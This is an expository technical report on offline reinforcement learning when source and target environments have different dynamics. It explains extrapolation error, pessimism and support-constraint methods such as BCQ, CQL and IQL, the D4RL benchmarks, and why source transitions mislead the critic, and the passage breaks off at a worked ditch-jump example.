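# Offline reinforcement learning when the source and target environments have different dynamics

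## What is offline reinforcement learning, and what changes when the data come from two environments?

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program from a fixed record of how a person or an earlier program behaved. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts. In the offline version, it cannot try actions itself and learns only from the record. This suits fields where experiments are expensive or dangerous but records accumulate anyway, such as robotics, autonomous driving and healthcare (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020, *D4RL*).

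Suppose a four-legged robot has walked around a warehouse for two years, and its operators have kept every log. Its hip joints have worn, and each now swings through only half its former range. The operators want a better walking policy for the robot as it is today, but they have only an afternoon of logs from after the wear. A command that used to carry a leg well forward now doesn't move it as far, so the body ends up in a different place. The old logs are still useful because much of what they record about balance and gait still holds, but training on them without accounting for the wear could produce a stride that the robot can no longer make.

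The same situation arises in medicine and driving. *DARA* (Liu, Zhang and Wang, 2022) gives the example of a patient with a short medical history, whose doctors have plenty of records from other patients with the same condition who respond somewhat differently to treatment. *Beyond OOD State Actions* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving car with many hours of data from city driving and a few samples from mountain roads.

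### States, actions, critics and actors

Reinforcement learning usually models an environment as a Markov decision process, a tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, \rho_0, \gamma)$. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states (for the robot, its joint angles and velocities) and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions (the commands to its motors). The dynamics $P(s'|s,a)$ give the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. The reward function $r(s,a)$ scores each step, $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

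A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a run is its discounted sum of rewards, and the aim is a policy with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now.

In the offline case, the learner cannot run $\pi$ to see how well it performs. It has a dataset $\mathcal{D} = \{(s,a,r,s')\}$ of transitions, each recording a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The policy that chose these actions is called the behaviour policy, $\pi_\beta(a|s)$. It is usually unknown and may be a mixture of several policies.

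Most of the methods in this field train two neural networks side by side. One is the critic, or Q-function, which estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\big[\gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\big]$$

Here $s_1$ and $a_1$ are the state and action one step later, and so on. Nobody has to wait for a run to finish to estimate this, because the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. The Bellman backup turns that identity into an update rule:

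$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

The dynamics determine the next state $s'$, and the policy chooses the next action $a'$. Offline, the dynamics $P$ are unknown, so recorded next states stand in for them. The critic learns by shrinking the squared gap between its two estimates:

$$\min_Q\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal{D},\ a'\sim\pi(\cdot|s')}\left[\big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma Q(s',a')\big)^2\right]$$

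(In practice the $Q(s',a')$ term comes from a slowly updated copy of the critic, which steadies the training.) The other network is the actor, which is the policy itself. Training pushes it towards actions that the critic rates highly:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\ a\sim\pi(\cdot|s)}\left[Q(s,a)\right]$$

The backup uses the next state $s'$ from the log and the next action $a'$ from the policy being trained, so the log may contain no example of that action in that state.

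### Extrapolation error

When a state-action pair is missing from the log, the critic has to extrapolate its value. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) introduced the term extrapolation error for the unrealistic values that the critic assigns to these unseen pairs.

As an invented example, suppose that the logged robot took only short steps from a certain posture, and that a short step there has a true value of 50. The critic is a neural network, so it returns a value for any action, including a long lunge that appears nowhere in the logs. The lunge would end in a fall and has a true value of 5, but the critic estimates 80. The actor follows the critic's ratings, so it shifts towards the lunge. The next backup updates the value of the logged action that led into this posture. With a reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, that value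 should be $1 + 0.99 \times 50 = 50.5$, but the backup uses the lunge's estimated value and gives $1 + 0.99 \times 80 = 80.2$. The error now affects the value of an action that the logs do contain, and further backups spread it to earlier actions.

The critic's estimates for unfamiliar actions can also be too low, but the actor favors actions with high estimates, so it tends to pick those the critic has overestimated. In online learning this does little lasting harm and may even help. The robot tries the lunge, falls over, and records the fall, and the critic's estimate comes down. Offline, the robot never tries the lunge, so nothing corrects the estimate.

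Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a simulated one-legged robot, using DDPG, an ordinary actor-critic algorithm with no offline safeguards. In one experiment, two agents trained simultaneously with the same algorithm on the same stored transitions, but only one acted in the simulator. The other did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, they gave the learner a million transitions from an expert. It soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged. The estimates were also unstable when the learner had a million highly exploratory transitions, so neither expert data nor a large, varied dataset prevented the problem.

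An action is out-of-distribution in a given state if the dataset rarely or never contains it in that state. Much of offline reinforcement learning aims to keep such actions from misleading the learner. Methods either lower the critic's values for these actions (pessimism) or restrict the actor to actions that the behaviour policy plausibly took (a support constraint).

### Two environments, one policy

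The worn robot adds a difficulty on the other side of the backup, in the recorded next state. Formally there are now two Markov decision processes, a source and a target:

$$\mathcal{M}_{\text{src}} = (\mathcal{S},\mathcal{A},P_{\text{src}},r,\rho_0,\gamma), \qquad \mathcal{M}_{\text{tar}} = (\mathcal{S},\mathcal{A},P_{\text{tar}},r,\rho_0,\gamma)$$

They share states, actions, rewards, starting states and discount factor, and differ only in their dynamics. The learner receives a large dataset $\mathcal{D}_{\text{src}}$ from the source and a small one $\mathcal{D}_{\text{tar}}$ from the target, with $|\mathcal{D}_{\text{tar}}| \ll |\mathcal{D}_{\text{src}}|$. It must find the policy with the highest expected return in the target:

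$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P_{\text{tar}}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{using only } \mathcal{D}_{\text{src}} \cup \mathcal{D}_{\text{tar}}$$

The policy's performance in the source environment does not matter. Some versions of the problem, such as the one in Liu and colleagues' *Beyond OOD State Actions*, allow several source environments at once.

The dynamics may differ for only some transitions. A restricted hip changes nothing while the leg stays within its new range, so many of the old transitions may still be correct. Under the definition in *DARA*, a mismatch exists if even one transition that the policy could encounter has a different probability in the target. Taken literally, this makes any finite dataset from an environment with random transitions mismatched even with that environment, because a finite sample never reproduces the probabilities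 exactly. Liu and colleagues therefore assume in their analysis that each action in a given state has a single fixed outcome. An out-of-distribution transition is one whose recorded next state the target would never, or hardly ever, produce from the same state and action.

Any more complex method has to beat two simple baselines. Target-only training ignores the source and runs an ordinary offline algorithm on the small target dataset. Plain mixing runs the same algorithm on both datasets together, with no correction. If source data make the final policy worse, this is called negative transfer, and *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes avoiding it as a central challenge of the field.

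The problem is called "cross-domain offline reinforcement learning", where "domain" means environment, or "off-dynamics offline reinforcement learning", as in *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Without the word "offline", "off-dynamics reinforcement learning" originally referred to a setting in which the learner could act in both environments. *ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) widens the term to four settings, depending on whether the learner can still act in only the source, only the target, both or neither.

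These settings differ considerably in difficulty. If the source is a live simulator, the learner can collect whatever its source data lack. If the target is live, the learner can try an action whose value it has overestimated and see it fail. *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering* (2023) covers learners that act in both environments and learners that combine a fixed source dataset with a limited number of new target trials. This report covers the remaining setting, where both datasets are fixed and the learner can neither collect more source data nor test actions in the target.

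### The robots and their datasets

Nearly all the published results come from four simulated robots, which run in a physics engine called MuJoCo and earn reward mainly for moving forward. Hopper has one leg and walker2d has two. Halfcheetah is a flat, two-legged runner, and ant is a four-legged robot. The first three also have standard offline datasets in D4RL, a public collection, and each dataset carries a grade that describes how Fu and colleagues obtained it:

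- Random: a million transitions from a randomly initialised policy.
- Medium: a million transitions from a policy whose training stopped early.
- Medium-replay: everything stored during training up to the point where the policy reached the medium level. These sets are much smaller, with 200,920 transitions for hopper and about 101,000 each for halfcheetah and walker2d.
- Medium-expert: two million transitions, half from an expert and half from a weaker policy.

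*Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also lists a fifth grade, expert, which consists of expert trajectories only.

Raw returns differ so much between robots that papers report a normalised score:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{J_\pi - J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{expert}} - J_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $J_\pi$ is the learned policy's average undiscounted return, and the other two terms are reference returns for a random and an expert policy. For halfcheetah, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the random return as −280.18 and the expert return as 12,135. A policy with a return of 6,000 therefore scores about 50.6, and each point is worth about 124 units of return. Scores can fall below 0 or above 100, and the results in *DARA* include −0.5 and 111.0.

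Researchers score the finished policy by running it in the target simulator. The learner receives no data from these runs, but researchers may use the results to choose settings such as the strength of a penalty. Fu and colleagues warn that this practice leads to over-optimistic expectations, because someone with a real robot and no simulator could not tune this way. They set aside separate tasks for tuning.

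### The usual mismatches and data budgets

Researchers create a mismatch by editing the simulated robot or its surroundings. The table lists the usual edits. The edits to body mass and joint noise come from *DARA*, and the others come from *ODRL*.

| Mismatch | What differs | Typical size | Role of the unmodified robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass | Mass of one body part | Half as heavy in the source | Target |
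| Joint noise | Random disturbance to one motor command | Up to ±0.05, in the source only | Target |
| Friction | All friction components | Target at 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times the source | Source |
| Gravity | Strength, not direction | Target at 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times the source | Source |
| Restricted joints ("kinematic") | Range of motion | Ant hips: ±30° in the source; ±24°, ±15° or ±6° in the target | Source |
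| Limb size ("morphology") | Size of limbs or torso | Ant legs at half size in the target, at the medium level | Source |

An ant with the medium hip restriction is very similar to the worn warehouse robot. Joint noise is subtler because the log stores the policy's command, but the body moves according to that command plus a disturbance. The recorded next state therefore results from a slightly different action than the one in the log.

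The last column affects how to read a result. In the mass and noise experiments, the standard robot is the target, so the small target dataset is a subset of D4RL and new source data are collected from an altered robot. In *ODRL*, the source data come from D4RL, and the policy must perform on the altered robot. The reference returns also change with the target, so a score of 50 on an ant with stiff hips need not mean the same raw return as a score of 50 on an unaltered ant.

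Two data budgets are common. The older one gives the learner 10% of a D4RL dataset as target data, plus a full-sized source dataset. Liu and colleagues used it in *DARA*, and *Contrastive Representation for Data Filtering in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports results with the same fraction. A cut of this size can hurt badly. On walker2d's medium data, the pessimistic algorithm CQL scored 79.2 with the whole dataset and 42.9 with a tenth of it. But "10%" covers a wide range: 200,000 transitions for medium-expert data, 100,000 for random and medium, and only about 10,000 for medium-replay on walker2d and halfcheetah. (For a real four-legged robot, the same paper used 30,000 transitions from the machine itself and at least a million from a simulator.)

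The newer budget is about 5,000 target transitions for every dataset grade. Episodes in these tasks are cut off after 1,000 steps, so the budget can amount to as few as five full episodes. In *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation with Optimal Transport and Dataset Constraint*, Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2025) justify this small budget by arguing that existing offline methods already perform well with plenty of target data, which makes source data unnecessary. That is reasonable, but the budget therefore selects for cases where source data can help most. It also leaves target-only training with between a half and a fortieth of the data it would have had under the 10% rule, so a method's lead over that baseline at one budget is weak evidence of its lead at the other.

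## How do pessimism and support constraints guard against unfamiliar actions?

An unfamiliar action such as the lunge causes harm when the critic overestimates its value and the actor then selects it. An offline method can intervene at either step.

Suppose that in one posture, 90% of the logged actions are a shuffle with a true value of 20, and the other 10% are a full stride with a true value of 60. A lunge, which never appears in the logs, has a true value of 5, but the critic's estimate is 80. The stride is the best of the three actions, but copying the logs produces it only 10% of the time, and following the critic produces the lunge.

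### Restricting the actor

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed a remedy in the same paper that named extrapolation error. Their algorithm, Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), lets the critic choose only among actions that resemble the logged ones. It first trains a generative model $G$, a network that learns to produce actions like those in the logs for a given state. At each decision it draws $n$ candidate actions from $G$, adjusts each by a small amount $\xi$ of at most $\Phi$, and takes the candidate with the highest estimated value:

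$$\pi(s) = \underset{a_i + \xi(s,a_i)}{\arg\max}\ Q\big(s,\, a_i + \xi(s,a_i)\big), \qquad a_1,\dots,a_n \sim G(s)$$

In the example posture, ten candidates would include at least one stride about 65% of the time, and the critic would then pick it over the shuffle. The lunge should never be among them if $G$ has learned the logs well. BCQ imitates the data when $n=1$ and $\Phi=0$, and becomes ordinary Q-learning when both are very large. It also trains two critics and gives more weight to the lower estimate in the backup, which lowers the value of states where the critics disagree.

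On simulated MuJoCo robots, BCQ was the only algorithm tested that matched or beat the behaviour policy in every task. When trained on data from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and with heavy noise otherwise, BCQ did much better than that expert. Plain imitation did better than BCQ when the expert data were clean.

BCQ needs four networks: the generative model, a second one that makes the small adjustments, and two critics. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked how little of an ordinary algorithm had to change. They took TD3, a standard actor-critic method, and added a single behaviour-cloning term (hence TD3+BC), which trains the actor to imitate the logged action:

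$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - \big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2\Big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\text{mean of } |Q|}$$

The first term pushes the actor towards highly rated actions, and the second penalizes it for distance from the logged action. Dividing the first term by the average size of $Q$ keeps the balance between the two from shifting when rewards are on a larger scale. This change to the actor's objective was enough to match the best offline algorithms of the time. It assumes that an action numerically close to a logged one is also safe to evaluate.

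SPOT (supported policy optimization), which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2022, puts the restriction on probability instead of distance. It estimates the behaviour policy's density $\hat\pi_\beta$ with a generative model, and requires the actor's choice to reach a minimum density:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q(s,\pi(s))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \log\hat\pi_\beta(\pi(s)|s) \ge \epsilon$$

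In practice SPOT replaces the constraint with a penalty by adding the estimated log-density, with an adjustable weight, to the actor's objective. This makes it easy to train, but the objective then somewhat favors common actions even among those above the minimum density.

### Staying within the data versus copying it

SPOT's constraint and TD3+BC's cloning term both keep the actor near the data, but they mean different things by "near". Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the support of a dataset at a state as the set of actions whose frequency there exceeds a small threshold:

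$$\text{supp}_{\mathcal{D}}(s) = \{a : \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{D}}(a|s) > \epsilon\}$$

A support constraint only requires that an action belong to this set. With a threshold of 5%, the shuffle and the stride both belong, so the policy may stride every time.

Distribution matching requires the policy to reproduce the frequencies as well. In *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models*, Deb, Wright and Banerjee (2026) write this as $D(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\beta(\cdot|s)) \le \varepsilon$, where $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are. A common choice for $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A policy that always strides has a KL divergence of $\ln(1/0.1) \approx 2.3$ from the logs, compared with only $\ln(1/0.9) \approx 0.11$ for one that always shuffles. If $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the policy can stride only about half the time. The constraint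 limits how often the policy takes the good action because most of the data are poor, even though the logs contain plenty of evidence about both actions.

TD3+BC has another form of this problem. Its actor outputs one action per state, and its cloning term penalizes the average squared distance from that action to the logged ones. This average equals the squared distance to their mean, plus a constant. Suppose the shuffle is a motor command of −0.5 and the stride is 0.5. The mean is then −0.4, so the cloning term pulls the actor close to the shuffle. If the critic pulls the other way, the actor may settle on a command near 0, which is not in the logged data.

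Support constraints require a density estimate, which is hard to get right when actions have many dimensions. They also treat an action with ten examples the same as one with ten thousand, even though a critic's estimate from ten examples may be far off by chance. Distribution matching avoids most of that risk by rarely taking actions with few examples.

### Changing the critic

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put the safeguard in the critic. Their method, CQL, adds a term to the usual squared error:

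$$\min_Q\ \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\mu(\cdot|s)}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

Here $y$ is the Bellman target, $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, and $\mu$ is a distribution over actions that follows either the current policy or the actions the critic currently values most highly. The first expectation pushes down the values of actions in $\mu$, and the second pushes up the values of actions in the dataset. If the policy takes an action as often as it appears in the dataset, the two pushes cancel. The lunge gets only the downward push because it never appears in the dataset.

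If the critic is an exact table of values and $\mu$ equals the policy, each update lowers the target by

$$\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

This deduction grows without limit as $\pi_\beta$ approaches zero, so the actor avoids the lunge. But it also grows as the policy takes the rare stride more often. In the example, with $\alpha = 10$, the stride and the shuffle both have an estimate of 24 once the policy strides 46% of the time, and the actor has no reason to stride more often. With $\alpha = 5$, it stops at 82%. CQL therefore works on the critic but has much the same effect as distribution matching. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the average deduction is exactly the Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence between the learned policy and the behaviour policy. The same paper shows that CQL performs worse on walker2d and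 halfcheetah as the share of random transitions in a mixture of random and expert data rises, as the example would suggest.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids the lunge by never asking for its value. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train a second network, $V(s)$, to estimate how good the better logged actions in a state are. It uses a lopsided squared error:

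$$\min_V\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\big|\tau - \mathbb{1}\{Q(s,a) < V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. If $\tau = 0.5$, errors in both directions count equally and $V$ is the ordinary average. A higher $\tau$ raises $V$ by giving more weight to actions that are better than $V$. Statisticians call the result an expectile. In the example posture, the average is $0.9 \times 20 + 0.1 \times 60 = 24$, and $V$ rises to 28 at $\tau = 0.7$, 40 at $\tau = 0.9$ and 57 at $\tau = 0.99$. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches 60, the value of the best logged action. The calculation never uses the lunge's false value of 80.

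The critic then uses $V$ in its backup, in place of the value of an action chosen by the actor:

$$\min_Q\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

Kostrikov and colleagues keep $V$ separate because applying the asymmetric error directly to $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$ would make an action look good if it had led to a good outcome once by chance. The ordinary squared error in the $Q$ update averages over lucky and unlucky outcomes.

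Finally, IQL trains the actor to imitate the logged actions, weighting each one by $\exp(\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s)))$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the weights raise the stride's share in the example from 10% to 86%. This step ties the policy to the data distribution, but the policy plays no part in training the critic. The expectile $\tau$ needs careful tuning. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a 2023 comparison of implementation choices, reports that a high expectile lowered IQL's total return by 16.2%.

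MOPO, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, takes a route through a learned simulator. It trains several neural networks on the dataset to predict the next state and reward, generates short simulated runs with them, and trains an ordinary algorithm on those runs with a reduced reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

The penalty $u$ estimates how unreliable the simulator is at that state and action. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) measures it by the standard deviation of the networks' predictions. Networks trained on the same data tend to agree where data are plentiful and diverge elsewhere, so the lunge should get a large penalty. Unlike IQL, MOPO can still choose an unlogged action if the networks agree about it. The method depends on disagreement being a reasonable indicator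 of error, but several networks can make the same mistake.

### The theoretical template

Jin, Yang and Wang gave the general idea a precise form in 2021, as pessimistic value iteration. Written with a discount factor in place of their fixed number of steps, the backup is

$$\hat Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[\hat V(s')\,|\,s,a\big] - \Gamma(s,a), \qquad \hat V(s) = \max_a \hat Q(s,a)$$

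where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ is an expectation estimated from the data. The term $\Gamma$ must be at least as large as the error in the estimated backup, with high probability. When there are few enough states and actions to count, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so an action with 10,000 examples needs a tenth of the deduction of one with 100. MOPO's $\lambda u$ sits in the same place in the backup as $\Gamma$. BCQ behaves roughly as if $\Gamma$ were infinite for actions outside the data and zero for the rest.

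If $\Gamma$ is large enough, the pessimistic estimate never exceeds the learned policy's true value, so a bad action cannot win through an inflated estimate. The remaining loss has a bound:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*,P}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Gamma(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The expectation is taken over the situations and actions that the best policy $\pi^*$ encounters, so only uncertainty there counts. The data must cover what a good policy would do, but they need not cover every action everywhere, an advantage that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) singles out. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, describes this requirement with a concentrability coefficient, which measures how thinly the data cover the places the target policy visits. If a good policy spends 20% of its time in a situation that makes up 0.5% of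 the data, the ratio of the two is 40. The number of samples needed grows with this coefficient, and if it is infinite, no method can reliably improve the policy without further assumptions.

### What the methods guarantee in one environment

An idealised version of BCQ, which stores values in a table and takes the maximum only over logged actions, has a sharper guarantee. Fujimoto and colleagues define a policy's extrapolation error as the difference between its true value and the value computed from the dataset's transition frequencies, $p_{\mathcal{B}}(s'|s,a)$. They prove that this error is zero for every reward function exactly when those frequencies equal the true probabilities at every state-action pair the policy visits. Matching the true probabilities could take infinitely many samples if the dynamics are random, but deterministic dynamics require only one sample of each state-action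 pair, so a policy then has zero extrapolation error if and only if it visits only logged pairs.

Such a policy exists if the starting state is in the dataset and the dataset is "coherent", meaning that the log also records what happened after each next state, unless the run ended there. Logs of complete runs meet this condition. The idealised algorithm then finds the best policy that stays within the log, given the usual requirements on sampling and learning rates. This policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy from any logged state. The proof also requires every recorded next state to come from the environment where the policy will run, which may not be true of source data.

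The proof does not apply to neural networks. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that existing batch methods failed to outperform the behaviour policy when that single policy had generated all the data.

CQL's main guarantee is that, for a large enough $\alpha$, the average of its estimates over the policy's actions is, with high probability, no higher than the policy's true value. The estimate for an individual action may still be too high. The required $\alpha$ shrinks as data accumulate, because the penalty only has to outweigh sampling error. But a lower bound is of little use if it is far too low. An estimate of minus one million for every unfamiliar action would satisfy the bound, but the actor could not use it to tell which of those actions were worth taking.

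### The cost of too much caution

Ni, Derman and colleagues show a drawback of pessimism in a gambling problem with two slot-machine arms. The log covers only one arm, which pays out half the time. Their networks' predictions differ about ten times as much for the unseen arm, so a method with a strong enough uncertainty penalty always plays the familiar one, even if the other pays far better. Their own method, NEUBAY, trains a policy with memory to do well on average across the models that fit the data. This policy tries the unseen arm briefly, losing a little reward if that arm is worse, and then settles on whichever pays more.

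On the 12 D4RL walking and running datasets, NEUBAY averaged 80.1 with no penalty, and adding penalties of increasing strength changed the average as follows:

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average normalised score | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |

Heavy caution lowered scores, and mild caution made almost no difference on average. The effect varied much more across individual datasets. On hopper's medium data, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, but on only 3 of 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. The best conservative method averaged 83.6 on the 12 datasets, higher than NEUBAY.

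NEUBAY also relies on long simulated runs to guard against overestimation. These often last 64 to 512 steps, so an action's value comes mostly from predicted rewards and little from the critic's estimate of what follows. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error in that estimate shrinks to about 8% of its size over 256 steps. When the researchers cut the runs off at a stricter uncertainty threshold, the average score fell to 22.5. Even the standard version is cautious in that it stops a run when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset.

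*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its method, PSPO, as "pessimism-free". PSPO samples from learned dynamics models without penalising uncertainty. It averaged 91.2 across 18 D4RL datasets, compared with 88.2 for the strongest competitor. (The reported significance level of 0.029 matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test on the same figures gives about 0.06.) But PSPO still uses a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the behaviour policy, and removing this penalty lowered scores by 5% to 79%, depending on the dataset. These results weaken the case for uncertainty penalties much more than the case for staying near the data.

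The right amount of caution may also differ from state to state. *UNIQ* (2026) adjusts pessimism to the coverage at each state, so that well-covered states aren't penalized for gaps elsewhere. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that the pattern of pessimism matters more than its amount. They trained networks to reproduce deliberately lowered values for a robot arm in four positions, 90 degrees apart, and then tested the arm at other angles. Increasing the deductions raised the test return from 0.76 to 0.99 when they were the same in all four positions, and the return was still 0.99 when they reached ten times the maximum return. Increasing them lowered the return from 0.76 to 0.23 when they differed between positions. In offline data, the pattern of deductions depends on which actions the behaviour policy tried. The theory assumes infinitely wide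 networks and the experiments cover one simple task, but the result suggests that less pessimism isn't always better.

Ni, Jain and colleagues make the broadest case against pessimism as a default. They argue that a policy that will keep adapting after deployment should retain some probability on uncertain actions, because it is hard to recover an action that training has nearly ruled out. They accept that some conservatism may still be necessary. Their argument is weaker for a fixed policy with no memory, such as BCQ or CQL would normally produce for the warehouse robot, because a policy that lunges and falls will lunge again the next time the robot reaches the same posture.

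## Why do these safeguards let wrong transitions through?

BCQ, CQL and the other methods respond to unfamiliar actions in different ways, but they all judge familiarity from states and actions alone. Neither BCQ's generative model nor CQL's penalty uses the recorded next state. Suppose the warehouse robot's old logs contain ten thousand long strides from a certain posture. These methods will still treat a long stride from that posture as familiar after the hip has worn, even though the leg no longer lands where it did in the logs.

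The critic uses the next state later, in the Bellman backup. If the recorded $s'$ comes from a source transition, the critic may value the action for leading to a position that the target robot would never reach. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that ordinary Bellman updates on source data can overestimate values for this reason. The actor then shifts towards the action, and the safeguards do little to stop it because the data contain many examples of that action.

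### Two lemmas about source data

Liu and colleagues put the argument formally in *DARA*. They treat a dataset as an environment in its own right, with transition probabilities $\hat P(s'|s,a)$ estimated from the records and set to zero for any transition that the records lack. For a policy $\pi$, a dynamics shift between the dataset and the target exists if at least one transition satisfies both conditions:

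$$d^\pi(s)\,\pi(a|s)\,\hat P(s'|s,a) > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat P(s'|s,a) \neq P_{\text{tar}}(s'|s,a)$$

Here $d^\pi(s)$ measures how often the policy visits state $s$ when it runs in the dataset's environment. The definition of shift therefore depends on the policy as well as the data. For example, a worn robot that strides faces a shift from the old logs, but one that only shuffles may not.

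If every action has a single fixed outcome, a dataset from the target has no shift from the target, and BCQ's guarantee relies on this. Source data offer no such assurance, and the paper's next lemma describes the consequence. Let $\mathcal{B}_{\text{src}}$ be the Bellman backup that uses the source dataset's next states, and $\mathcal{B}_{\text{tar}}$ the one that uses the target's true dynamics. When there is a shift, the two give different results for some state in the source data and some action that the policy might take there. With fixed outcomes, the difference is

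$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{src}}Q(s,a) - \mathcal{B}_{\text{tar}}Q(s,a) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s'_{\text{src}},a')\big] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s'_{\text{tar}},a')\big]$$

The reward cancels because the two environments share it. In this form, the lemma also requires the critic to give the two next states different values. If the worn robot lands two centimetres short but is just as well placed to continue, the backup is still right even though the recorded transition is wrong.

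*Beyond OOD State Actions*, also by Liu and colleagues, extends the reasoning to combined source and target data. It proves that keeping the policy within the support of the mixed data cannot guarantee zero extrapolation error in the target. A mixed dataset can easily contain a transition whose frequency differs from its true probability in the target, and the policy can take the action that produces it while staying within the data's support. Liu and colleagues call this problem out-of-distribution transition dynamics and address it separately in the critic, alongside a support constraint on the actor.

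Dynamics mismatch can be treated separately from other causes of error because more source data do not remove it. Fujimoto and colleagues had listed a related cause of extrapolation error, "model bias", in which a finite sample of random outcomes skews the estimate of the dynamics. That bias shrinks as the sample grows if the source and target are the same environment, but if they differ, more source data only bring the estimate closer to the source's dynamics. *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Data Sources* (2023) similarly distinguishes sample uncertainty, which comes from finite data, from source uncertainty, which would remain even if the learner knew every source environment perfectly.

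Methods that learn a simulator have the same weakness. If MOPO's networks are trained on data from the source, their predictions of what happens there can agree closely, which makes the penalty small, but all be wrong for the target. Liu and colleagues point out in *DARA* that a larger source dataset would not reduce this error.

### A jump that works only in the source

Suppose the robot stands at the edge of a ditch. A safe step gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. A jump gives a reward of 0. In the source, the robot clears the ditch and reaches a state worth 10, but in the target its hips are worn and it falls into the ditch, a state worth 0. The discount factor is 0.9. The dataset contains 10 safe steps, 9 source jumps and 1 target jump.

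A critic trained on the mixture with the usual squared error learns the average of the recorded outcomes:

$$Q(\text{jump}) = 0 + 0.9 \times \frac{9\times 10 + 1\times 0}{10} = 8.1, \qquad Q(\text{safe}) = 1$$

The jump's true value in the target is 0. A policy that follows this critic always jumps and earns 0, when it could have earned 1.

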